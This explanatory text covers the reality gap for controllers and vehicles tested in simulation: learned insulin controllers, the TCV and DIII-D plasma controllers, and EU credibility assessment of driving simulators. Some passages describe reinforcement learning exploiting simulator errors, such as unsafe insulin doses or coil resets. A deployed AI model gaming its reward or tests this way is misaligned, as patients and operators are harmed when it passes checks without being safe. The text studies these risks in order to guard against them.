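A reinforcement learning controller learns from how its doses score on virtual patients, not by copying an original controller, so any error in the simulator can shape its behaviour directly. Suppose the score rewards time in the target range, and simulated glucose levels off at 75 mg/dl after a large dose that would take a real patient to 60. The controller will learn to give the large dose, because the simulated glucose stays in range.

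*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and limits the dose to reduce the danger. Its tests used 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from Simglucose, an open-source copy of the UVA/Padova simulator. The paper describes the simulator as FDA-approved and as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability", which goes well beyond what FDA accepted. Simglucose also reproduces the 2008 version, which underestimated low glucose, the outcome a safety limiter is supposed to prevent.

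Ten virtual adults are also a small sample. Even if a controller kept all ten safe, it could fail up to 26% of adults from the same distribution, at 95% confidence. The tests left out adolescents, although Dalla Man and colleagues note that diabetes is harder to control in children and adolescents than in adults.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether controllers trained to respect safety limits still do so when the patients differ from those in training. It also studies a "shield", a second learned model that forecasts the effect of each proposed dose and blocks doses that look unsafe. Developers can add a shield without retraining the controller.

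The paper warns that people may rely too much on a shield whose forecasts fail under unmodelled disturbances, and that researchers may improve simulator scores without making patients safer. It recommends tests that include noise and rare events, not just "parametric shifts", which change the numbers in the same equations. This matters because a new virtual patient normally differs from the old ones only in those numbers. A controller could succeed with thousands of new virtual patients without being tested on one with a fever, and a shield trained in the same simulator would not have been trained on one either.

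In a related criticism, *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used ten virtual adults to test whether accurate forecasts lead to good doses. A learned forecaster was more accurate than a rule-based one on data recorded under existing treatment, but gave worse control once its forecasts determined the doses. New doses lead to glucose levels that are rare in the recordings, so the forecaster has to work outside the conditions it learned from. Developers of shields face the same difficulty, because a shield matters most when the controller proposes an unusual dose.

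With little extra work, developers could train a controller in the 2008 version of the simulator and test it in the 2018 version, which has stronger insulin effects at low glucose and insulin sensitivity that changes between meals. This could reveal failures before anyone wore the pump, but even if the controller passed, developers would still need evidence from people about exercise, which the simulator does not model.

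## A fusion plasma controller trained entirely in simulation

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. In 2022, the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control the magnets of a tokamak called TCV. Like some learned insulin controllers, the network had been trained only in a simulator.

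### Learning by trial when trials are scarce

In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, each action earns a score. Because an action can have effects much later, training maximises a sum of present and future scores,

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps and γ is a discount of at most 1. The TCV network acted 10,000 times a second and trained with a discount of 0.99, so a score 10 milliseconds ahead counted for about 37% of an immediate one.

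A tokamak is a poor place for a learning controller to make its early mistakes. EPFL, the Swiss university that runs the TCV tokamak, notes that only a few research centres have a working machine. Each run, or discharge, lasts one or two seconds on TCV. A badly controlled plasma can disrupt, meaning it suddenly escapes confinement and releases its energy into the machine. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) state in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner surfaces of ITER, a much larger tokamak now under construction.

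In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) used a simulator that takes about two seconds to calculate each step, so a one-second discharge of 10,000 steps takes more than five hours. Training one controller took 40 hours with 1,000 copies of the simulator running at once, equivalent to roughly 7,000 full discharges. A real tokamak running 30 discharges a day would need about eight months to provide the same amount of practice, and the training might destroy it.

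### How training finds a simulator's errors

As with the insulin controllers, a controller can earn reward from errors in the simulator, and training is more likely to find those errors when it searches widely. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers would all score 80 out of 100 on the real machine, and the simulator's errors shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best simulated score will be about 96, but that controller is no better than the others and only had the most favourable error. Actual training can do worse than this, because it keeps adjusting the controller towards whatever scored well.

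*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples from evolutionary search, another kind of automated trial and error. In one, virtual creatures that Karl Sims was evolving to swim exploited badly simulated physics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning will inevitably exploit even the tiniest simulator inaccuracies, producing controllers that fail catastrophically in the real world. The TCV experiments show that such failure can be avoided, but the team took several precautions to prevent it.

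### What the TCV simulator included

TCV has 19 magnetic coils that researchers can control separately. Conventionally, engineers calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced both the precalculated currents and the separate controllers with one neural network. It receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the desired plasma shape and current, and sets the voltage of every coil.

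The simulator calculates how currents in the coils, the metal vessel and the plasma affect one another. It assumes that magnetic force balances the plasma's pressure at every moment, and treats the total plasma current much like current in a simple circuit. The team added sensor noise and delays, and power supply delays and offsets, based on measurements from TCV.

To keep the calculation fast enough, the simulator leaves out how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes their effect with two numbers, one for pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. It also assumes that the doughnut-shaped plasma is the same all the way round, so instabilities that break this symmetry cannot occur in the simulator.

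Although the controller was trained entirely in simulation, the team used past experiments to choose realistic ranges for the plasma's properties and started each simulated run from a plasma state reconstructed from a real discharge.

### Randomising the values nobody knows

Nobody can measure the plasma's electrical resistance or its two profile numbers directly during a discharge. Degrave and colleagues therefore drew new values at random for each simulated run and hid them from the controller, so it had to learn to cope with every combination. Engineers call this domain randomisation, or parameter randomisation, and use it widely in robotics.

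A simplified example shows why varying the simulator's parameters helps. Suppose the target plasma current is 150 kiloamperes (kA), and the steady current equals voltage divided by resistance. If the simulator always uses a resistance of 10 microohms, a controller can earn full reward by applying 1.5 volts and ignoring its measurements. If the resistance varies between 8 and 12.5 microohms, a constant 1.5 volts scores badly. The controller does better by starting at 1.5 volts and adding 0.1 volts for each kiloampere the current is below target, or subtracting 0.1 volts for each kiloampere it is above.

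| Real resistance (microohms) | Current with a fixed voltage | Current with the adjusting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 187.5 kA | 152.8 kA |
| 10 | 150 kA | 150 kA |
| 12.5 | 120 kA | 146.7 kA |
| 20 (outside the training range) | 75 kA | 137.5 kA |

Randomisation therefore protects against a wrong value if the true value is in or near the range. Widening the range reduces accuracy if no single rule can suit every value in it.

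Randomising the simulator's parameters does not protect against missing physics. On the TCV tokamak, a power supply can get stuck at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction. The plasma current would then drift regardless of the voltage the controller requested. No value of the plasma resistance reproduces this fault, so it would not appear in any number of randomised runs. Someone has to know about the fault and either add it to the simulator or train the controller to avoid it.

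The TCV simulator also kept each plasma property constant throughout a run, whereas the properties of a real plasma can change during a discharge. Randomising these properties between runs covers many different plasmas, but not plasmas whose properties change during a run.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) divides the reality gap into differences in what the controller observes, what its actions do, how the system responds and how the reward is calculated. The TCV team randomised values of the first three kinds. Differences in the reward need a different remedy. *Physical AI* (2026), for example, recommends checking whether runs that count as successes in simulation also succeed physically.

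### Keeping the controller where the simulator is good

The team knew that the simulator represented some plasma states poorly. They could not fix all of these inaccuracies, so they trained the controller to avoid those states. If a simulated run entered one, the program stopped the run and gave the controller a large negative reward. The team used the same method to train the controller to stay within operating limits, such as the maximum coil current.

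The team dealt with the real machine's stuck power supplies through the reward rather than by simulating the fault in detail. The reward marked coil currents near zero as undesirable, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction, so that the current crossed zero quickly.

The rest of the reward measured how close the plasma was to its targets. The program gave each objective a quality between 0 and 1 and combined them in a way that emphasised the worst. Tracey and colleagues give one formula for this:

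combined score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ),

where xᵢ is the quality of objective i, wᵢ is its weight and α is zero or negative. If the shape scores 0.9 and the current 0.3, with equal weights, an α of 0 gives the ordinary average, 0.6. An α of −5 gives 0.33, so the controller gains little by perfecting the shape while neglecting the current.

Stopping conditions work only for simulator weaknesses that someone has identified. They shape what the controller learns but do not restrain it after training. If an unexpected disturbance pushes the real plasma into a forbidden state, the network keeps issuing commands, although it has had little practice in that region and the simulator modeled the region incorrectly.

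### How it performed on the machine

In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, which the team had not adjusted after its simulated training. In a basic test, the network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm, changed its boundary and returned it to a state suitable for shutdown. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable. The table gives root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

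| Experiment | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma, which is harder to stabilise | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity", a D shape facing the other way | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Past discharges could have supplied little or no training data for this configuration.

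The heated experiment is the most informative about the reality gap, because the simulator did not model heating. The team attributes the controller's robustness in this experiment to the randomised plasma properties. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The shape errors are less exact than they look because software reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, using the same force-balance equation as the simulator. The reconstruction typically agrees with camera images to within about 1 cm, which is more than the shape error in the basic sequence. The results also come from individual demonstrations, which are not enough to calculate a reliable failure rate.

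### Better in simulation, less so on TCV

Tracey and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first controller, tried to make the method more accurate and faster. One change was to give the maximum reward only for a perfect plasma shape. They then tested three controllers on the simple task of holding a plasma still for a second.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV | Ratio |
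|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm | 1.8 |
| Updated training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm | 2.0 |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm | 4.8 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. One possible explanation is that the plasma's resistance during that discharge was near the edge of the range used in training, and the more finely tuned controller was less robust to this. The difference may also be due to chance, since each controller was tested in only one discharge. Either way, the researchers concluded that further improvement in simulation would do little to improve real performance on this task until they reduced the reality gap.

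In the snowflake task, the stricter reward reduced the error in positioning two key points of the magnetic field from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV, a drop of 52% (the paper's text gives 59.7%). But the controller's vertical oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

Training time fell from 40 hours to about 10 after the team divided the discharge into three parts and let some simulators start in the middle. Coil currents reset at the start of each part, which gave the controller a new way to exploit the simulator. It could have learned to drive the coils too hard because a part could end before the coils reached their limits. The team prevented this by also training on complete discharges, and found no sign of the problem on TCV.

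The researchers also tested, in simulation, how well a trained controller handled changes to its original task. It scored 98.5 out of 100 on the original task and 97.3 when the target plasma was 2 cm lower, but 84.7 at 10 cm and 33.5 at 20 cm. A controller trained for one discharge therefore needs new training, or at least a new simulated test, when the plan changes substantially.

### A simulator learned from past discharges

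The leading cause of disruptions is the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. Physics-based calculations of when it will start are far too slow to guide a running experiment. Seo and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States, and used it as the simulator to train a second network, the controller.

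The first network takes profiles of the plasma's temperature, density, rotation and other properties, along with the planned settings. It predicts the plasma pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of a tearing instability, from 0 to 1. In each training step, the program picked a recorded plasma state, the controller chose a heating power and a plasma shape, and the first network predicted the result. The reward was

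- the predicted pressure, if the likelihood T was below a threshold k
- k − T otherwise.

With the threshold k set to 0.5, the reward is 2.0 for a normalised pressure of 2.0 and a likelihood of 0.4. If the pressure rises to 2.3 and the likelihood to 0.6, the reward falls to −0.1, so the controller learns to keep the pressure high while keeping the likelihood below the threshold.

In a comparison discharge under conventional control, a tearing instability led to a disruption. Controllers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma going until the planned end of its main phase. The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. It kept reducing the heating until it reached a minimum that engineers had set for another reason and that the training had not included. When an instability approached, the controller could not reduce the heating any further.

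Seo and colleagues also report that the estimated likelihood stayed just below 0.5 throughout the successful discharge. This is weak support because the estimate comes from the same network that was used to train the controller. The plasma did not disrupt, which is better evidence but comes from only a few discharges.

### What records add and what they cannot contain

A simulator trained on records can include effects that nobody knows how to calculate quickly, such as the tearing instability that the TCV simulator's assumptions exclude. Its training data also contain the noise and quirks of real sensors. However, the records cover only settings that operators chose to try, and the simulator has no physical equations to rely on outside the recorded states.

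If operators always reduced the heating when pressure approached a dangerous level, the records would contain no examples of high pressure with strong heating, and the learned simulator would have to extrapolate. If it predicted that the plasma would stay stable, reinforcement learning would steer the controller towards that combination. Driving scenes generated by networks trained on road recordings raise the same concern.

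Seo and colleagues reduced this risk by starting every training step from a recorded state and restricting the settings to ranges used in earlier experiments. They also checked that the inputs during their experiments fell within the range of the training records. This check can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, as with the collision-avoidance data. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's records but doubted that these were varied enough, especially for plasma shapes that nobody had produced.

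Accurate predictions on recorded data don't guarantee a useful simulator either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a network that simulates a four-legged robot. The published recording contains no falls, and every simulator Singh trained from scratch on such data produced controllers that fell over or stood still in a separate physics model. He also made 18 adjusted copies of the original developers' simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's movement better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed. He did not use a real robot, so the exact numbers may not carry over to one, but the result is a reason to judge a learned simulator by the controllers it produces.

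The simulator Singh studied automatically discourages a controller from entering unfamiliar states. Five networks make each prediction, and the program reduces the reward when they disagree. Singh found that the disagreement ranked predictions by error well but badly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within the stated margin, whereas 68% would fall within a well-calibrated margin. A developer could use the disagreement to discourage risky states, but not to calculate how far a prediction might be wrong.

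### The work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied simulator-trained magnetic control to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports successful tests on DIII-D, including during sudden changes in how well the plasma holds its heat. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained a controller in one simulator, compared it with the existing DIII-D controller in an independent one, and then tested it on the machine. The independent simulator is a safeguard here, as it is when testing a reactor network.

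*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) trains a controller to build the plasma up through its early phases. According to the paper, most of this research starts with a plasma that already has the intended shape. The early phases are harder to cover because the plasma's behaviour changes abruptly during them.

A controller trained on historical data has also been run on a real tokamak, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes. It followed its targets for the plasma's rotation, but with persistent errors. Its settings also differed considerably from those in a simulated repeat of the experiment. The paper attributes this mainly to the rotation measurements, which were processed by different programs in the simulation and on the live machine. Real historical data can therefore differ from the data a controller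 receives in operation.

### Experiments, not safety functions

All of these are experiments on research machines, and none of the controllers is a certified safety function. Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". They recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler backup controller or an automatic interlock, for a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions.

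PACMAN, a newer Princeton system that combines several learned models, follows this principle. It has run in five experiments on DIII-D, and Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* reports that it applies safety limits regardless of the models' outputs. The failure of the cautious DIII-D controller showed that training needs to include such limits too.

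## How driving simulators are assessed, and how far they differ from the road

Researchers on an experimental tokamak can accept an occasional disruption while they find out how good their simulator is, but a company developing a driverless vehicle has to know more about its simulator before the vehicle goes on public roads. Regulators therefore ask the manufacturer for evidence about the simulator as well as the vehicle.

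### Why road tests are not enough

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle's design (type approval) before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision, such as shuttles in a fixed area, lorries between two depots and cars that park themselves. Such a vehicle must not be riskier overall than a human-driven one doing a comparable job. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

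By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. This is an even larger task than driving RAND's 275 million miles.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add that road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. A simulator can run thousands of near-collisions overnight without endangering anyone, and repeat them after every software change.

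### What a driving simulator contains

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The scenario is the road and the weather. The actors are the other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Perception covers the sensors and what they record, and localisation is the estimate of the car's own position. Actuation covers steering, braking and the car's physical response. The last part is the computer that runs the driving software.

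Each part of a simulator can introduce its own errors. Simulated drivers may always leave generous gaps, or a simulated camera may have no dirt on its lens. A model of the brakes may respond a tenth of a second too quickly. Errors can also combine; for example, a late detection matters more if the brakes are slow too.

Answering most safety questions requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, for example, the simulator has to change how large the vehicle ahead appears. An open-loop test plays a fixed recording to the software and checks its responses. This can measure how well the software recognises a van, but it can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

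Engineers have names for the usual mixtures of real and simulated parts.

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Everything, including a simplified version of the driving logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The car, its sensors, the road and the traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the control unit that will run it | The signals that reach the control unit, and the surroundings |
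| Driver-in-the-loop | A person at the controls | The surroundings, to test how people and automation interact |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole car, on a track or a test bench | Some or all of its surroundings |
| Mixed reality | The car, the track and most of each sensor signal | Vehicles, people or obstacles added to the signal |

These labels are only a rough guide. Two vehicle-in-the-loop tests can differ in whether the camera images show a real road or a rendered one, so a report that gives only the label omits the information an assessor needs most.

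### The credibility assessment

EU Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show it is credible. The European Commission considers five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). This assessment defines an "envelope" of conditions within which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator.

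The assessment starts with how manufacturers manage their simulation tools. They often release new versions of a simulator, and a result from one version may not hold for the next. They must therefore store every version that produced data for certification, describe what changed between versions, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If a simulation includes randomness, they must also be able to rerun it with exactly the same outcome, so that an engineer who sees a crash in one run can reproduce it.

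The manufacturer then has to show that its staff are competent, both those who validate the simulator and those who use it afterwards. Someone who doesn't know that the simulator was compared only with dry roads might use it for wet ones. The regulation is unclear about who judges this competence. It says the authority "may not substitute its judgment" "with that of the manufacturer", which could mean that the authority must form its own view or that it must defer to the manufacturer's.

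A criticality assessment determines how much scrutiny each model needs, based on how badly people could be hurt and how strongly the simulated results influence the decision. The FDA assesses model risk for medical simulations in much the same way. A model of tyre grip would need the full assessment, while a program that draws charts of the results would probably need none.

The rest of the assessment covers the simulator's scope and assumptions, verification, validation and uncertainty. The Commission has published a technical interpretation of the regulation. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes the six appendixes to that document, which contain examples and resources.

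The United Nations has developed similar requirements, because many countries base their vehicle rules on UN texts. In its guidelines, it recommends comparing virtual tests with physical ones and asks manufacturers to justify relying on a simulator beyond the scenarios in which they validated it. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a proposal from the UN's economic commission for Europe, turned the guidelines into draft provisions for a planned UN regulation and a planned global technical regulation. In March 2026 the Commission was still describing the UN framework as "evolving". A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, for cars whose drivers remain responsible, also includes principles for assessing virtual tests.

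The planned global technical regulation matters most for countries without type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. A manufacturer there could carry out the same credibility assessment, but no approval authority would check it.

### A car cutting in

A cut-in happens when another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The EU regulation specifies when a driverless vehicle has to avoid the collision. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, measured when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if this time is longer than

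v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, β is the strongest braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength (0.3 seconds). For a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted, β is 6 metres per second every second. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

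If a driverless taxi is travelling at 60 km/h and a van cuts in at 30 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres a second. The limit is then 8.33 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 7.9 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who could fall if it braked hard, the limit is 1.9 seconds, or about 16 metres.

The regulation applies these limits regardless of environmental conditions. Tyres on packed snow can't provide the assumed braking, so a manufacturer would have to exclude snow from the ODD or make the taxi keep its closing speeds low.

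The rest of this example uses illustrative figures. The manufacturer lists six closing speeds, three gaps, three sideways speeds, three kinds of vehicle (car, motorcycle and bicycle) and three patterns of movement (steady, accelerating and slowing). Combined with dry and wet roads by day and night, these make 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,944 combinations. The manufacturer can stage about 40 of them on a test track with soft dummy vehicles, and plans to simulate the others. Because simulation would provide 98% of the cases and an error could kill someone, the simulator needs the full assessment.

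The engineers state the question of whether the taxi avoids the collision whenever the rule requires it to. They record the simulator's assumptions, for instance that the van's driver does not react and that wet roads reduce grip but produce no spray. They also freeze the simulator version and document the training of everyone who will use it.

In *verification*, the engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly. At a steady braking rate of 8 metres per second every second, which good tyres can manage on a dry road, the taxi should get another 8.33² ÷ 16 = 4.3 metres closer to the van before it matches the van's speed. A simulator that updates every 0.1 seconds and moves the taxi at its old speed during each step gets about 4.8 metres. Updating every 0.01 seconds reduces the error to about 4 cm.

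The engineers then run a sensitivity analysis, varying each input to see which ones matter. Detecting the van 0.1 seconds later adds 0.83 metres to the stopping distance, while a 5% longer braking distance adds 0.22 metres. The engineers should therefore concentrate on measuring when the sensors detect the van.

To validate the simulator, the manufacturer reproduces each of the 40 track tests in it and compares the smallest gap between the vehicles. It accepts the simulator only if the simulated and real gaps differ by no more than 0.5 metres in every pair. It treats any simulated run with a smallest gap of less than 1 metre as unresolved and repeats it on the track. The EU regulation sets neither figure, but the manufacturer has to justify its tolerance as acceptable for the purpose of the test.

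On a dry road with a 7.9-metre gap, the simulated taxi stops closing on the van with 1.5 metres to spare, and the real taxi with 1.3 metres. The difference of 0.2 metres meets the criterion. On a wet road, the simulated taxi has 1.2 metres to spare and the real one has 0.4. The real taxi avoids the van on both roads, so it passes both tests, but the simulator fails on the wet road because the difference of 0.8 metres does not meet the criterion.

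The recordings show that spray from the van's tyres delayed detection by about 0.1 seconds. The manufacturer can either restrict the simulator to dry roads and test wet ones on the track, or add spray to the sensor model and compare the result with new track tests. A match with the old tests would be weak evidence, because the engineers would have adjusted the spray to match them.

*Uncertainty.* Even a simulator that meets the criterion is not exact. Suppose the remaining errors have standard deviations of 0.03 seconds in detection time (0.25 metres), 5% in braking distance (0.22 metres) and 0.1 metres in recorded positions. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is

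√(0.25² + 0.22² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.35 metres.

Two standard deviations are 0.7 metres, so the 1-metre margin is reasonable at this closing speed. Running the simulator 10,000 more times would not reduce this uncertainty, because every run would use the same imperfect models.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator's results can be wrong in two ways. With false confidence, the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, and with a false alarm, it fails in simulation but would pass on the road. The missing spray in the example makes false confidence more likely. False confidence is the more dangerous error because nobody investigates a pass. False alarms waste engineers' time and can lead them to change software that was working.

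A single accuracy figure can hide how far a simulator differs from the road. Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 scenarios in a simulator, and the real car would fail 20 of them. The simulator finds 15 of these failures, misses five, and reports another 30 that would not happen on the road. Its results match the road in 965 scenarios, or 96.5%, even though it missed a quarter of the real failures and two-thirds of the failures it reported were false.

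Stricter acceptance criteria reduce false confidence but cause more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matched tests in simulation and reality and report all four outcomes, with separate results for scenarios close to the pass mark.

Their mapping of the research, from October 2026, suggests that few people have worked on this directly. They screened 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and kept 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 179 (76%) propose ways to reduce the gap, and 56 only measure it. Reducing the gap is useful, but a method that makes simulated images twice as realistic may still leave them too unrealistic for a given test.

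The mapping sorts the studies' measurements into four main families.

| Family | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Share of vehicles that a detector finds in simulated and real images | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Difference between the simulated and real paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Difference in acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collisions, or time to collision | 34 |

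Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two families, and three report all four. Measuring image quality alone can't show whether a simulator's errors affect safety, because an error in the simulated sensors affects safety only if it changes how the car drives enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. A better image may change nothing, while a small timing error can determine whether the car stops before the van.

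The 61 is not a count of good studies. A project to develop a better radar model may need only one family of measurements, and reporting two families does not prove that one caused the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many studies traced an error all the way to the test result. Their search also excludes unpublished industrial work, which probably includes much of the relevant testing.

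### Four ways to test the same small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), which shares two authors with the mapping, reports an earlier experiment that compares test results directly. It tested a small model car indoors in four ways: software only, vehicle-in-the-loop with fully simulated sensor data, mixed reality with simulated objects in real sensor data, and ordinary driving. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car to within a millimetre, a precision that would be hard to get outdoors.

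The car had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. It had learned from nearly 180,000 examples collected over 50 laps of real driving. The other system used a depth sensor to find obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them.

The researchers set up three situations. In the easy one, the obstacles stood on straight sections after bends. In the hard one, on the same track, one obstacle stood on a bend and the other just after it. The third used a different track in a room that the network had never seen. The table shows how often the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

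| Situation | Driving system | Real car | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
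| New room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

With the same camera system, the software-only simulator gave a false alarm in every run of the hard situation and false confidence in every run in the new room. The researchers attribute the false alarms to simulated images that looked unlike the real ones the network had learned from. In the new room, they think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the real differences that confused the network. Because the errors can go in opposite directions, always being a little more cautious cannot correct for them.

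The simulation gave false confidence in the hard situation when the car used the depth sensor. To find the cause, the researchers gave the planning software the true obstacle positions instead of the sensor's estimates. The car then completed all eight runs in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception. The largest distance between the simulated and real paths, compared in order along the route, also fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

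Separate tests of steering and speed showed that the simulated car travelled 30% too far on the same throttle setting. Its turning circle was 45% too tight to the left but about 14% too tight to the right, perhaps because the model had been calibrated on right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which the real car does the moving, removed nearly all of these errors. Removing them had little effect on the test results, and perception was the larger problem for this car.

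Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all six rows. It keeps most of the real sensor signal, so the obstacle was the only simulated part that could mislead the car. But its accuracy declined with distance. The simulated outline of a single obstacle overlapped the real one by 81% at 40 cm and 68% at 160 cm. With two obstacles, the overlap at 160 cm was 29%.

The experiment is small, so some of the agreement could be chance. If the true failure rate in the hard situation were 50%, a perfect test method would show exactly four failures in eight runs only 27% of the time, and two or fewer about 14% of the time. The two failures in vehicle-in-the-loop testing are therefore compatible with the four on the real track. The differences of five out of five and three out of three are harder to attribute to chance.

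The car was also toy-sized and drove on simple tracks, and the simulator's graphics were not photorealistic. The researchers concede that these limitations may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, though larger or smaller, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators, which is plausible, but this experiment cannot show it.

### How near is near enough?

The taxi manufacturer compared simulation with reality in 40 cases and wants to rely on simulation in the other 1,904. The EU regulation requires enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios that were not used for validation. The manufacturer still has to find an argument that its simulator meets this goal.

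How a simulator's error changes with speed can sometimes be predicted from physics. If a simulator always detects a van ahead 0.03 seconds too early, the resulting distance error grows in proportion to the closing speed. If it also makes the braking distance 5% too short, that error grows with the square of the closing speed.

| Closing speed | Error from detection | Error from braking | Total error in the gap |
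|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.08 m | 0.02 m | 0.11 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.25 m | 0.22 m | 0.47 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.42 m | 0.60 m | 1.02 m |
| 60 km/h | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 1.37 m |

This simulator would meet the 0.5-metre criterion in every track test up to 30 km/h. At 50 km/h its error would exceed the 1-metre margin, so the taxi could pass in simulation but hit the van on the road. Because the engineers know how the errors grow, they can calculate that the simulator is "near enough" up to just over 30 km/h. They could also validate at 10 and 60 km/h and interpolate, which is safer than extrapolating beyond the highest speed tested.

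Physics does not provide such an answer when a small change in conditions causes a sudden error. Spray may be negligible on a damp road but blind a sensor on a slightly wetter one. A motorcycle may be easy to detect until it is partly behind a van. Learned perception makes this worse, because a small change in an image can change what the network recognises.

In the model-car experiment, the easy and hard situations had the same room, track, car and simulator, and differed only in where the obstacles stood. In the easy situation, simulation and reality agreed in every run. An assessor who took this as validation would have trusted the simulator in the hard situation, where its results for the camera system were wrong every time.

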